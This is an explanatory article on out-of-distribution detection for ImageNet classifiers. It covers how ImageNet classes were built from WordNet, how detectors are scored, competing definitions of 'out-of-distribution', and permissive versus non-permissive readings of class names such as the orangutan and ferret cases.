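# When an image counts as out-of-distribution: permissive and non-permissive criteria for unknown classes

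## Known classes, unknown classes and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when an image classifier has received a picture of something outside its list of classes. Suppose a classifier that knows the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark, receives a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan. One of those classes is named both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, which zoologists now reserve for the orangutans of Borneo. The photograph could therefore count as either a known class or an unknown one, depending on which name is used.

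Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) raise the case in *In or Out?* because anyone who builds a test set has to decide whether such a photograph is OOD. Under a permissive criterion it may count as OOD because it falls outside one reading of the class, while under a non-permissive criterion it may not, because it falls inside another. The decision determines whether a detector that accepts the photograph has made a mistake, and researchers rank detectors by counting such mistakes.

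### Why a classifier always names a class

The list of classes is the classifier's label set, and it stays fixed after training. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows a class from the label set and OOD if it shows none. A standard classifier has no output for "none". For each image it computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities:

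p_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_c exp(o_c)

Here o_i is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all K classes. The probabilities therefore add up to one whatever the image shows, and one of them is the largest (barring an exact tie). Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

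A network sometimes spreads the probability thinly over many classes when given a strange image, so a low maximum probability can help detect such images. But Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, cite earlier findings that networks make confident predictions even for irrelevant or unrecognisable inputs. Training on examples of "everything else" is not much of a solution either, because a picture might show endlessly many things, and Liang and his co-authors consider retraining on them intractable.

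### WordNet and ImageNet

The builders of ImageNet took the meanings of its class labels from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes how it groups words into sets of synonyms, or synsets, each of which stands for one concept. The names in a synset are its keywords, and most synsets also have a gloss, a short definition. One of Miller's examples has the keywords "leaf", "leafage" and "foliage" and the gloss "the main organ of photosynthesis in higher plants". "Leaf" is also in a synset for sheets of paper and another for the hinged part of a table, since an ambiguous word has one synset per meaning. ImageNet's classes separate meanings in the same way. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", which is one class for the bird and another for the machine.

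WordNet's synsets separate the different meanings of a word, but the words within a synset are not necessarily equivalent. The glossary in WordNet's manual, *wngloss*, requires only that they be interchangeable "in some context". Two keywords can be interchangeable in one sentence but not in another, so an object may fit one name of a class and not another.

WordNet also arranges its noun synsets in a hierarchy. A sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant. The broader concept is the parent, or "hypernym", and the narrower one is the child, or "hyponym". Two concepts with the same direct parent are siblings.

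The full ImageNet attaches photographs to this hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, about 650 per synset. Researchers usually call this collection ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-1k is the subset used in an annual competition, whose organisers chose its 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another. In its final form, it has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

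That rule holds only within ImageNet-1k. An ImageNet-1k class can have both parents and children elsewhere in ImageNet-21K, yet each ImageNet-21K image has only one label. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) shows that an image labelled "swan" also belongs to every class above it in the tree: "aquatic bird", "bird", "vertebrate" and "animal". A researcher who picks unknown classes by removing the 1,000 known labels from ImageNet-21K can easily end up with a parent or a child of a known class.

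The list of 1,000 classes was also partly a matter of convenience. Only 639 classes appeared in all five competitions from 2010 to 2014. The organisers dropped "New Zealand beach" and similar classes in 2011, when they added a task that required drawing a box around each object. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, and the list has not changed since.

Most of the photographs came from search engines. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the builders searched for each keyword in a synset, then added the name of a parent concept if that name appeared in the synset's gloss. The gloss for "whippet" describes a small slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that each image already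 had a proposed label at this stage, the synset used to search for it.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the candidate images in batches. Each batch came with a single target concept, its WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). The workers judged whether each image contained the object, even when it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Harder concepts needed more votes. Five workers might have to agree that an image showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat.

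Workers were good at confirming whether an image showed a given class. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected 1,500 test images themselves and found 5 wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. But workers never saw alternative labels, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* stresses. Answering "yes" to "is there a whippet here?" doesn't establish whether the image also shows another class, or whether a similar class would have been a better label. OOD test sets depend on both, and the 99.7% figure measures neither.

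### A score, a threshold and ten images

An OOD detector has two parts, a score function S and a threshold τ. The score function assigns each image x a number that is meant to be higher for ID images. The detector accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Ten images with invented scores are enough to show how researchers grade a detector.

| Image | Status in the test set | Score |
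|---|---|---|
| whippet | ID | 0.95 |
| zebra | ID | 0.90 |
| sea lion | ID | 0.85 |
| Sumatran orangutan | OOD | 0.80 |
| hay | ID | 0.70 |
| plate | ID | 0.60 |
| donut | OOD | 0.50 |
| bagel | ID | 0.40 |
| pyramid | OOD | 0.30 |
| fireworks | OOD | 0.20 |

FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, starts from the ID images. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them, then asks what share of the OOD images gets through as well. With six ID images, accepting five would be only 83%, so the detector has to accept all six and the threshold falls to the bagel's 0.40. Two of the four OOD images, the orangutan and the donut, score at least that much. FPR@95 is therefore 50%, and lower would be better. (On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, the same rule lets the detector turn away 2,500 ID images.)

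AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give 50% on average. Six ID and four OOD images make 24 pairs. The OOD orangutan scores higher than the ID hay, plate and bagel, and the OOD donut scores higher than the bagel. The ID image scores higher in the other 20 pairs, so AUROC is 20/24, or 83%.

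AUROC and FPR@95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, against cropped pictures from another dataset. The baseline detector's AUROC of 95.3% looks high, but its FPR@95 was 34.7%, meaning that it accepted about one unknown image in three as known. Their method, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image before scoring it. ODIN raised AUROC by less than four points, to 99.1%, but cut FPR@95 to 4.3%.

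Suppose the evaluator decides that the orangutan photograph should never have been in the OOD set, and removes it. The detector and its scores stay the same, but only one of the three remaining OOD images passes the threshold, so FPR@95 drops from 50% to 33%. AUROC rises from 83% to 94%, since the ID image scores higher in 17 of the remaining 18 pairs.

### The scores that recur

Most of the detectors in the ImageNet literature are post-hoc: they compute a score from a classifier that somebody has already trained, without retraining it. They differ mainly in which part of the network they read. A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers h, its features, and a final linear layer then turns the features into logits. Three common scores, with the formulas that Bitterwolf and colleagues give, read only the outputs:

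- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): s = max_c p_c. This is the standard baseline, the classifier's confidence in its top class.
- MaxLogit: s = max_c o_c. It takes the largest logit before softmax has removed the overall level.
- Energy: s = log Σ_c exp(o_c). This is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so every class contributes, though large logits dominate.

For the earlier toy logits, (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10), MSP is 0.67 both times, while MaxLogit rises from 2 to 12 and Energy from about 2.4 to 12.4. If unfamiliar images tend to produce low logits for every class, MaxLogit and Energy can therefore detect a drop that MSP cannot.

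The other four scores are computed directly from the features. They depend on where the features of each known class normally lie, as estimated from the training images. We write μ_c for the average feature vector of class c.

- Mahalanobis distance: s = −min_c d_c(h), where d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c) and C is a covariance matrix that all classes share. It measures how far the image lies from the nearest class average, and a step counts for more in directions where the training features vary little.
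- Relative Mahalanobis distance: s = −min_c [d_c(h) − d_all(h)], where d_all is the same kind of distance to the average of all training images, with its own covariance matrix. The subtraction discounts whatever makes an image unusual for every class alike.
- ViM (virtual-logit matching): s = −exp(o_0) / (Σ_c exp(o_c) + exp(o_0)). The extra logit o_0 is proportional to the length of the part of h that lies outside the main directions of the training features. ViM reads both features and logits.
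- Cosine similarity to class means: s = max_c (μ_c · h) / (‖μ_c‖ ‖h‖). Only the angle between the feature vector and the class average counts. A variant, relative cosine, passes the similarities through a softmax first.

The division is not entirely clean, since the logits are a function of the features, but a feature-based score can use information that the final layer discards. None of the seven formulas needs an example of an unknown class. Unknown classes are introduced in the test set, and choosing them requires someone to judge what the known classes cover.

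### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition, a related line of research, requires a system to reject images of unknown classes and also to label images of known classes correctly. An OOD detector isn't scored on the labels, so FPR@95 and AUROC don't change if the classifier accepts the hay photograph from the table but calls it a plate.

Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, object to AUROC for this reason. They prefer a curve that plots the correct classification rate against the false positive rate on unknown images as the threshold changes. The correct classification rate is the share of known images that pass the threshold with the right label. If the toy scores are treated as softmax probabilities and the threshold is just under 0.40, the mislabelled hay lowers the correct classification rate to five out of six, while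 the false positive rate is still 50%. In practice the two tasks often differ little. Liang and colleagues, for example, run the original classifier, unchanged, on whatever their detector accepts.

Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that evaluations of open-set recognition, like those of out-of-distribution detection, assume that unknown images contain no known classes. They found similar faults in the test sets of both fields.

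Some open-set researchers avoid part of the difficulty by drawing both known and unknown classes from the 1,000 in ImageNet-1k. Palechor and colleagues do this in three versions. In the first, 116 classes of dog are known and 166 classes of non-animals are unknown. In the second, 30 classes of hunting dog are known and 55 classes of other four-legged animals are unknown. In the third, 151 mixed classes of animals, plants and objects are known and 164 classes from the same broader categories are unknown. Because no ImageNet-1k class is an ancestor of another, no unknown class here can be a subclass of a known one, at least by WordNet's tree, but the two can still be similar. Palechor and colleagues consider the first version a fair test for OOD detectors, and think it very unlikely that such detectors could tell known from unknown in the third.

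## Three meanings of "out-of-distribution": new class, changed appearance, wrong prediction

The previous section called an image OOD if it shows no class from the label set. Most researchers use the term this way, but some apply it to any image that looks unlike the training data, and others to any image the classifier gets wrong. A pencil sketch of a whippet is therefore OOD in some papers and ID in others.

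### The definitions

The literal definition treats the training data as random draws from a distribution over image-label pairs, and an image is OOD if it comes from a different distribution. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote a formal version for their benchmark because they could find none in earlier work. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every ε > 0, some region of image-label pairs holds more than δ of its probability and less than ε of the training distribution's. Roughly, the two distributions don't overlap. A photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because that image could not appear there with the label "car".

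The usual definition, from the previous section, depends only on the label. An image is out-of-distribution if its true class y is not in the label set Y_ID (y ∉ Y_ID). In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call this new-class detection and say most work in the field uses it.

The third definition depends on a particular classifier f. An image x with true label y is OOD when f misclassifies it, so that f(x) ≠ y. Three groups argued for this definition within about a year, using different terms. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, speak of failure detection. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the images "out-of-model-scope", and Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, call the task model-specific OOD detection. An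 image of an unknown class is always OOD under this definition, because none of the classes f can predict is correct.

Of the three definitions, only failure detection depends on the model, so some OOD images become ID when a better classifier replaces the old one. Under the other two, an image's status depends on the training data or the label set.

Researchers also distinguish between the ways test data can differ from training data. Covariate shift is a change in how known classes look: P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes absent from the label set, so that the test and training labels don't overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), however, defines semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. Taken literally, that describes familiar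 images with new labels, but a photograph of an unknown animal is normally a new image too. Averly and Chao let both the images and the classes change, which fits the usual test sets better.

### Four images

Suppose a classifier knows the ImageNet-1k classes and has learned them almost entirely from photographs. Giraffes are not among them.

| Image | From a different distribution? | Class outside the label set? | Misclassified? |
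|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil sketch of a whippet | Yes | No | Depends on the classifier |
| Clear photograph of a giraffe | Yes | Yes | Yes, always |
| Ordinary photograph of hay, labelled "plate" by the classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Blurred photograph of a zebra | Depends on the blur | No | Depends on the classifier |

Only the giraffe gets the same label under all three definitions. The hay photograph is a normal member of the training distribution, so rejecting it is wrong under the first two definitions and correct under the third.

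The blurred zebra is a problem for the distribution definition because blur comes in degrees, and some training photographs are already a little blurred. Guérin and colleagues show the same difficulty with brightness. They tested a standard network, a ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 test images brightened by increasing factors. It classified 93.7% correctly at normal brightness, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at factors of two, three and four. They see no obvious factor at which the images stop belonging to the training distribution. In their view, only the training images themselves unambiguously belong to it.

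The choice also changes the measured error rates. As an example, we can add the whippet sketch, with an invented score of 0.25, to the ten images and scores from the previous section. We assume that the classifier mislabels the sketch and the hay but labels the other known objects correctly.

| What counts as OOD | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The four unknown images and the sketch | 40% | 87% |
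| The four unknown images only | 75% | 75% |
| Every image the classifier gets wrong | 50% | 83% |

All three rows use the same eleven scores. If the sketch counts as OOD, its low score is a success. If it counts as ID, accepting it requires lowering the threshold to 0.25, which also accepts the pyramid.

### What each definition is for

New-class detection suits people who want to extend a classifier. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues give data collection and continual learning as the uses of new-class detection. Someone looking for new categories to label has no use for sketches of whippets or misclassified images of hay.

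A change of distribution can matter even when no class is new and the classifier is still accurate. For instance, a hospital may want to know, before accuracy falls, that its images now come from a different X-ray machine. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier detectors that separate sunny road scenes from rainy or snowy ones. But a single image is poor evidence of which distribution it came from. Guérin and colleagues suggest a less ambiguous definition for sets of images, in which a set is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Applying this definition to consecutive images could reveal a decline in accuracy over time, although whether a set counts as OOD would again depend on the classifier.

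Failure detection suits systems that have to act on the classifier's answer, such as self-driving cars or landing drones. They need to discard wrong answers, whatever caused them, and keep the right ones. Rejecting a correctly labelled sketch throws away a usable answer, which Guérin and colleagues describe as a loss of availability.

Jaeger and colleagues' main complaint is that many OOD papers present their detectors as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but then measure how well the detectors separate one dataset from another. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it calls an ordinary ape a bear, the standard test counts a detector as correct for accepting that image, because apes are a known class.

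### Known classes that look different

In new-class detection, a blurred dog is in principle not OOD, because "dog" is in the label set. In practice, researchers left such images out of their tests or disagreed about whether to count them as OOD. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes these opposing treatments. Generalized ODIN, a method from 2020, counted every image with covariate shift as OOD.

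Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took the opposite position. They argued that the point of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, so a detector should accept known classes that look different and reject only new ones. They built three benchmarks for this. In the medical one, the training data are about 4,900 chest X-rays from one Spanish collection, labelled for COVID-19. X-rays of COVID-19 patients from two other sources are ID despite their different appearance, and CT scans and X-rays of hand bones are OOD.

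In the benchmark of handwritten digits, the Energy score failed outright: it accepted nearly everything, including pictures of clothes. Yang and colleagues' own score, SEM, tries to remove appearance from the calculation. They assume that an image's features x consist of a part x_s that carries the meaning and a part x_n that carries the style, and that the two are independent:

p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n), so log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

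SEM estimates p(x) from the network's final features, and p(x_n) from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect style. A sketch is unusual by both measures, so the subtraction can cancel much of the effect. The independence assumption is strong, since fish tend to appear with blue water, but SEM clearly outperformed the existing methods on all three benchmarks.

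Zhang and colleagues brought the full-spectrum setting to ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*. This setting keeps the same unknown images but adds images of known classes with covariate shift to the ID side of the test. They found that it seriously challenged every current method. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) helps explain why, with tests on subsets of ImageNet-21K graded by semantic and covariate shift. Detectors did best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift was small, so changes in appearance interfered with detection even when the task was to find new classes.

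### Counting the classifier's mistakes

Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors from four research communities that had rarely tested against one another. Their test data included ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes and entirely new classes. They scored each detector by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the classifier's error rate on the images the detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Unlike AUROC, AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy, so a classifier that makes fewer mistakes improves the score.

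No method beat the softmax baseline, MSP, across the whole range. MaxLogit illustrates the pattern. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and new classes from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, its AURC was 27.0%, against 32.1% for MSP. On ordinary test images from wildlife cameras, where all the errors are confusions between known species, MaxLogit's AURC was 9.0% and MSP's 6.2%. (For new classes, Jaeger and colleagues leave out the known images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the figure reflects new classes only.)

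They also found that standard numerical precision had made MSP perform worse. When a network is very confident, its probabilities are so close to one that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly one, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%. MSP's reputation as a weak baseline may be partly due to this rounding.

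Guérin and colleagues asked how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They combined 27 OOD datasets with two networks and simulated a detector that rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. On the datasets of new classes, in the median case, it caught fewer than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on images of known classes, which it accepts by definition.

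That percentage depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of 10,000 known images wrong. If the test set also has 10,000 unknown images, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If it has only 100 unknown images, the detector catches 100 of 700, or 14%. When unknown objects are rare, a perfect detector could therefore miss a far larger share of errors than in Guérin and colleagues' results. Their ResNet-34 even got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, though these images have the strongest claim to being in-distribution.

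In the dispute over covariate shift, Averly and Chao regard the two older policies as special cases. It makes sense to reject every sketch if the classifier gets them all wrong, and to accept every sketch if it gets them all right. Real classifiers get some right and others wrong, as Averly and Chao's results show for two ImageNet variants, one made up of sketches and the other of "renditions" such as paintings, toys and tattoos. CLIP is a family of models trained on images with their captions. The last two columns give MSP's FPR@95 if every sketch and rendition counts as OOD.

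| Classifier | Sketches: accuracy | Renditions: accuracy | Sketches: not rejected | Renditions: not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.1% | 36.2% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | 35.5% | 60.6% | 78.4% | 92.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 59.6% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 96.1% |

A typical sketch is OOD for the ResNet50 and ID for the largest CLIP model. The better a classifier handles changed images, the worse MSP scores at detecting them, so counting that as a failure of MSP penalises the robustness that people want. When Averly and Chao counted only misclassified images as OOD, MSP was usually the best of their five detectors on known classes, with or without covariate shift. No detector was consistently best on new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* reports a similar split, with MSP slightly worse than MaxLogit at detecting new classes and better at detecting failures.

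Some later work, particularly in safety engineering, also aims to detect failures. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses Guérin and colleagues' definition partly to avoid having to say what is OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but for an input that fails to activate the internal features on which the model's predictions normally rely. The model's prediction for such an input could still be correct.

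### What a classifier's scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept OOD detection as a goal but object to the methods used for it. A classifier learns whatever separates its known classes and has no reason to learn anything else. They imagine a network that tells cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may confidently call it a cat. Feature-based scores measure whether the image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is uncertain which known label to choose. Neither kind of score measures whether the image comes from a different distribution than the training images.

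The airplane example is only an illustration. In their experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The model could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

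They found related problems in networks trained on ImageNet-1k:

- They trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both known and unknown images, which a real detector never gets to see. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate ImageNet-1k from the ImageNet-OOD images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That seems too strong, since a nonlinear method might separate features that a linear one can't.
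- Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. But the useful directions differed between OOD datasets, so nobody could choose them without knowing what the unknown images would be.
- Many ImageNet images show objects from several known classes, and the network is rightly unsure which label to give. Logit-based scores separated these ID images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

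Li and colleagues also consider using larger networks or adding a class for "anything else". Larger networks help, but improvement is slow. Even the largest they tested, trained on internet-scale data, left more than 5% of error that the oracle couldn't remove. The extra class works only for unknown images that resemble its training examples. When they trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples, it recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.

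Treating images with low p(x) as unusual does not always detect unknown data best, even when the model of the training distribution is correct. In their one-dimensional counterexample, known data follow a normal distribution around 0 and unknown data one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the known data ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model centred far to the left fits the known data very badly, but it ranks points by how far right they lie, which is the best possible ranking here and gives an AUROC of about 92%. The best ranking depends on the ratio of the two densities, p(x|OOD)/p(x), and the known data can be used to estimate only the denominator.

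The argument shows that these scores come with no guarantee, but they can still carry information about new classes. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. In the graded tests of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, so they do respond to differences in meaning. Switching to failure detection answers part of the objection, because uncertainty about the label is sensible to measure when the aim is to catch wrong labels. But the score still misses the failure when the classifier confidently labels the airplane "cat".

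Failure detection also requires deciding what each class name covers. The definition f(x) ≠ y, which Guérin and colleagues call unambiguous, requires a true label y. If a classifier calls a Sumatran orangutan an "orangutan", the prediction is correct only if that class includes the Sumatran species. This is a question about the label set. The choice between a permissive and a non-permissive criterion therefore arises in new-class detection, where y ∉ Y_ID has no definite answer until someone specifies how broadly to read each name in Y_ID.

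## Permissive and non-permissive readings of a class name

The term "non-permissive" comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used it to explain how they chose the classes for NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), an OOD test set of 5,879 images that they checked one by one. Under their "non-permissive interpretation", an OOD image must not fit the definition of any keyword of any ImageNet-1k class. For example, if a class has four names, a photograph that fits any one of them is excluded.

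*In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* uses the phrase only once and doesn't name its opposite. Its appendices list NINCO's 64 classes and show examples of kept and removed images, but don't explain why each class qualified. The best guides to the rule are the orangutan and elephant seal cases in the main text.

### The two criteria in symbols

Bitterwolf and colleagues state their rule in words, so the notation here is not theirs. W_c is the set of keywords of class c, and E(w) is the set of images that keyword w describes. An image x is OOD under

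- the permissive criterion if, for every class c, x lies outside E(w) for at least one keyword w in W_c;
- the non-permissive criterion if, for every class c, x lies outside E(w) for all keywords w in W_c.

Every class has at least one keyword, so an image that lies outside all of a class's keywords also lies outside at least one of them. The non-permissive set is therefore contained in the permissive set. The disputed images are those in the permissive set but not in the non-permissive set. Each fits at least one keyword of some known class, but not all the keywords of any one known class.

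Another way to put this is to give each class a broad version B_c and a narrow version N_c:

B_c = ⋃ E(w) and N_c = ⋂ E(w), both taken over all keywords w in W_c

An image is OOD under the non-permissive criterion if it lies outside the broad version B_c of every class, and OOD under the permissive criterion if it lies outside the narrow version N_c of every class. A class with only one keyword can't produce disputed images, because its broad and narrow versions are the same. Adding a keyword can only enlarge B_c and shrink N_c, if it changes them at all, so classes with many near-synonyms tend to allow more disputed images.

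N_c can shrink to almost nothing. One ImageNet-1k class has the keywords "ear", "spike" and "capitulum". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet-1k validation images and found that the overwhelming majority in this class show corn. If "capitulum" has its botanical meaning, the flower head of a plant such as a daisy or thistle, a corn cob fits "ear" but not "capitulum", so almost every image in the class would be OOD under the permissive criterion. The definition implies this when every keyword is read literally, though nobody would build a test set that way.

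(A corn cob lying next to a daisy would create a further problem. The photograph fits "ear" because of the cob and "capitulum" because of the daisy, although neither object fits both. To rule this out, N_c should include an image only if a single object in it fits all the keywords.)

### Orangutans and elephant seals

ImageNet-1k's orangutan class has four keywords: "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and *Pongo pygmaeus*. A photograph of a Bornean orangutan fits all four, so it is ID under both criteria. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits the first three but not *Pongo pygmaeus*, the name of the Bornean species. If the picture shows nothing else from the label set, it is OOD under the permissive criterion, because one keyword doesn't fit, but not under the non-permissive criterion, because the other three do.

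Zoologists used to treat all orangutans as a single species, *Pongo pygmaeus*. Under that classification, the four keywords cover the same animals, so the two criteria agree. Now that zoologists have split the species, a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan is OOD under the permissive criterion, even if it predates the split. The split makes no difference under the non-permissive criterion, because "orangutan" still covers both species.

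The photograph of a northern elephant seal is OOD under both criteria because it fits no keyword of the known class "sea lion". Many people would struggle to tell the two animals apart, but Bitterwolf and colleagues rule that an elephant seal is not a sea lion. Among other biological differences, sea lions have visible ears, unlike elephant seals.

| Photograph | Fits "orangutan"? | Fits *Pongo pygmaeus*? | Fits "sea lion"? | Permissive criterion | Non-permissive criterion |
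|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornean orangutan | Yes | Yes | No | Not OOD | Not OOD |
| Sumatran orangutan | Yes | No | No | OOD | Not OOD |
| Northern elephant seal | No | No | No | OOD | OOD |

An image of an animal counts as OOD if the animal does not fit the meaning of any known class name, even if its own name resembles one. NINCO includes photographs of false killer whales as OOD even though "killer whale" is a known class, because the false killer whale is a different species.

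"Permissive" and "non-permissive" are easy to mix up because they describe entry to the OOD set rather than how the known classes are read. The non-permissive criterion reads the known classes broadly and so admits fewer images to the OOD set, while the permissive criterion reads them narrowly and admits more. Volkov and colleagues use "permissive" differently, for a way of scoring classifiers that gives credit for naming any of the known objects in an image. Their permissive scoring is lenient towards the model, whereas in OOD detection the non-permissive criterion is the lenient one, at least towards a detector that accepts disputed images.

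### The fairness argument

Bitterwolf and colleagues adopted the rule so that detectors "are treated fairly". Their argument is brief, but it can be spelled out:

1. Many ImageNet images fit one keyword of their class but not all of them.
2. A detector that accepts such an image as known has made no error.
3. If a test set labels an image OOD, accepting that image counts as an error.
4. So no image that fits a keyword of a known class should have the label OOD.

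The claim about ImageNet's images is plausible because its builders searched for each keyword separately, and an image did not have to fit every keyword. A search for "orangutan" would presumably return both species, and a crowd worker checking the results would have little reason to reject either.

Bitterwolf and colleagues don't report how many images fit only some of their keywords. They say only that the class could include Sumatran orangutans. A primatologist could determine whether it does by checking the class's roughly 1,300 training images.

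The evidence for ferrets is better. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier paper from Volkov's group, describes a review of four ImageNet classes from the weasel family. One is the black-footed ferret, a wild North American species, but the class also has the plain keyword "ferret". The review found effectively no valid examples of the wild species in the class, and the corrected labels use the name "domestic ferret" instead. Under the permissive criterion, a photograph of a pet ferret would be OOD because it isn't a black-footed ferret, even though the class mostly shows pet ferrets. Penalising a detector for accepting that photograph would be unfair. The non-permissive criterion avoids this because a pet ferret fits the keyword "ferret".

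Whether accepting a disputed image is an error also depends on what the detector is for. If a conservation group uses the classifier to count Bornean orangutans, accepting a Sumatran orangutan is a mistake, whatever the training images showed. It is also a mistake for someone looking for species to add to the label set. These users have already decided which reading they want, so a test set built for them can follow it. But ImageNet-1k is a general benchmark, with no such user to choose between its keywords.

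The argument also moves from premises about images like those in the training data to a broader conclusion about anything that any keyword describes. If every training image in the orangutan class showed a Bornean orangutan, the non-permissive rule would still keep Sumatran orangutans out of the OOD set, but it would do so because of the meaning of the word "orangutan" rather than the training images.

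### Dictionary meanings and training images

The keyword rule works well as long as the class names describe the images, but sometimes they don't. Volkov and colleagues report that the class "tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, tigers and oncillas, which are small wild cats from Central and South America. If someone takes "tiger cat" to mean a striped pet and adds oncillas to an OOD test set, a detector might be penalized for accepting an animal that the classifier was trained to label "tiger cat".

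The alternative is to define each class by what its images show. Volkov and colleagues did this when they revised the class definitions for their new labels. But they worked only on the validation images and made no claims about the training set, which earlier work had found to differ from the validation images. The fairness argument depends on the training set, because the classifier learned from it.

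Defining classes by their images also makes labelling mistakes part of the definition. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, more than half of the images in the "weasel" class are wrong, with many showing minks, ferrets and other relatives. If the images define the class, all of these animals count as weasels. Using dictionary definitions prevents this, but sometimes penalises a detector for what its classifier learned from bad labels. For a test set, it is safest to leave out any image that fits a keyword or shows something that regularly appears in the class. NINCO's stated rule covers only the keywords.

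Dictionary definitions do not always settle whether an image shows a known class. NINCO includes 100 photographs of dune thistle, whose flower head is botanically a capitulum. Because "capitulum" is a keyword of a known class, applying the rule literally would exclude any of these photographs that show a flower head. They can stay only if WordNet's definition of the class, which refers to spikes of grain, limits what the keyword means. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that they followed both WordNet's glosses and dictionary definitions of the keywords, but they do not say which takes priority when the two disagree.

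The gloss is the fairer standard here, because a detector whose classifier learned the class from pictures of corn should reject a thistle. Some such limit is necessary anyway, because "ear" and "spike" have meanings that nobody intended for this class. Without one, a photograph of a human ear could never be OOD.

### Expert and everyday names

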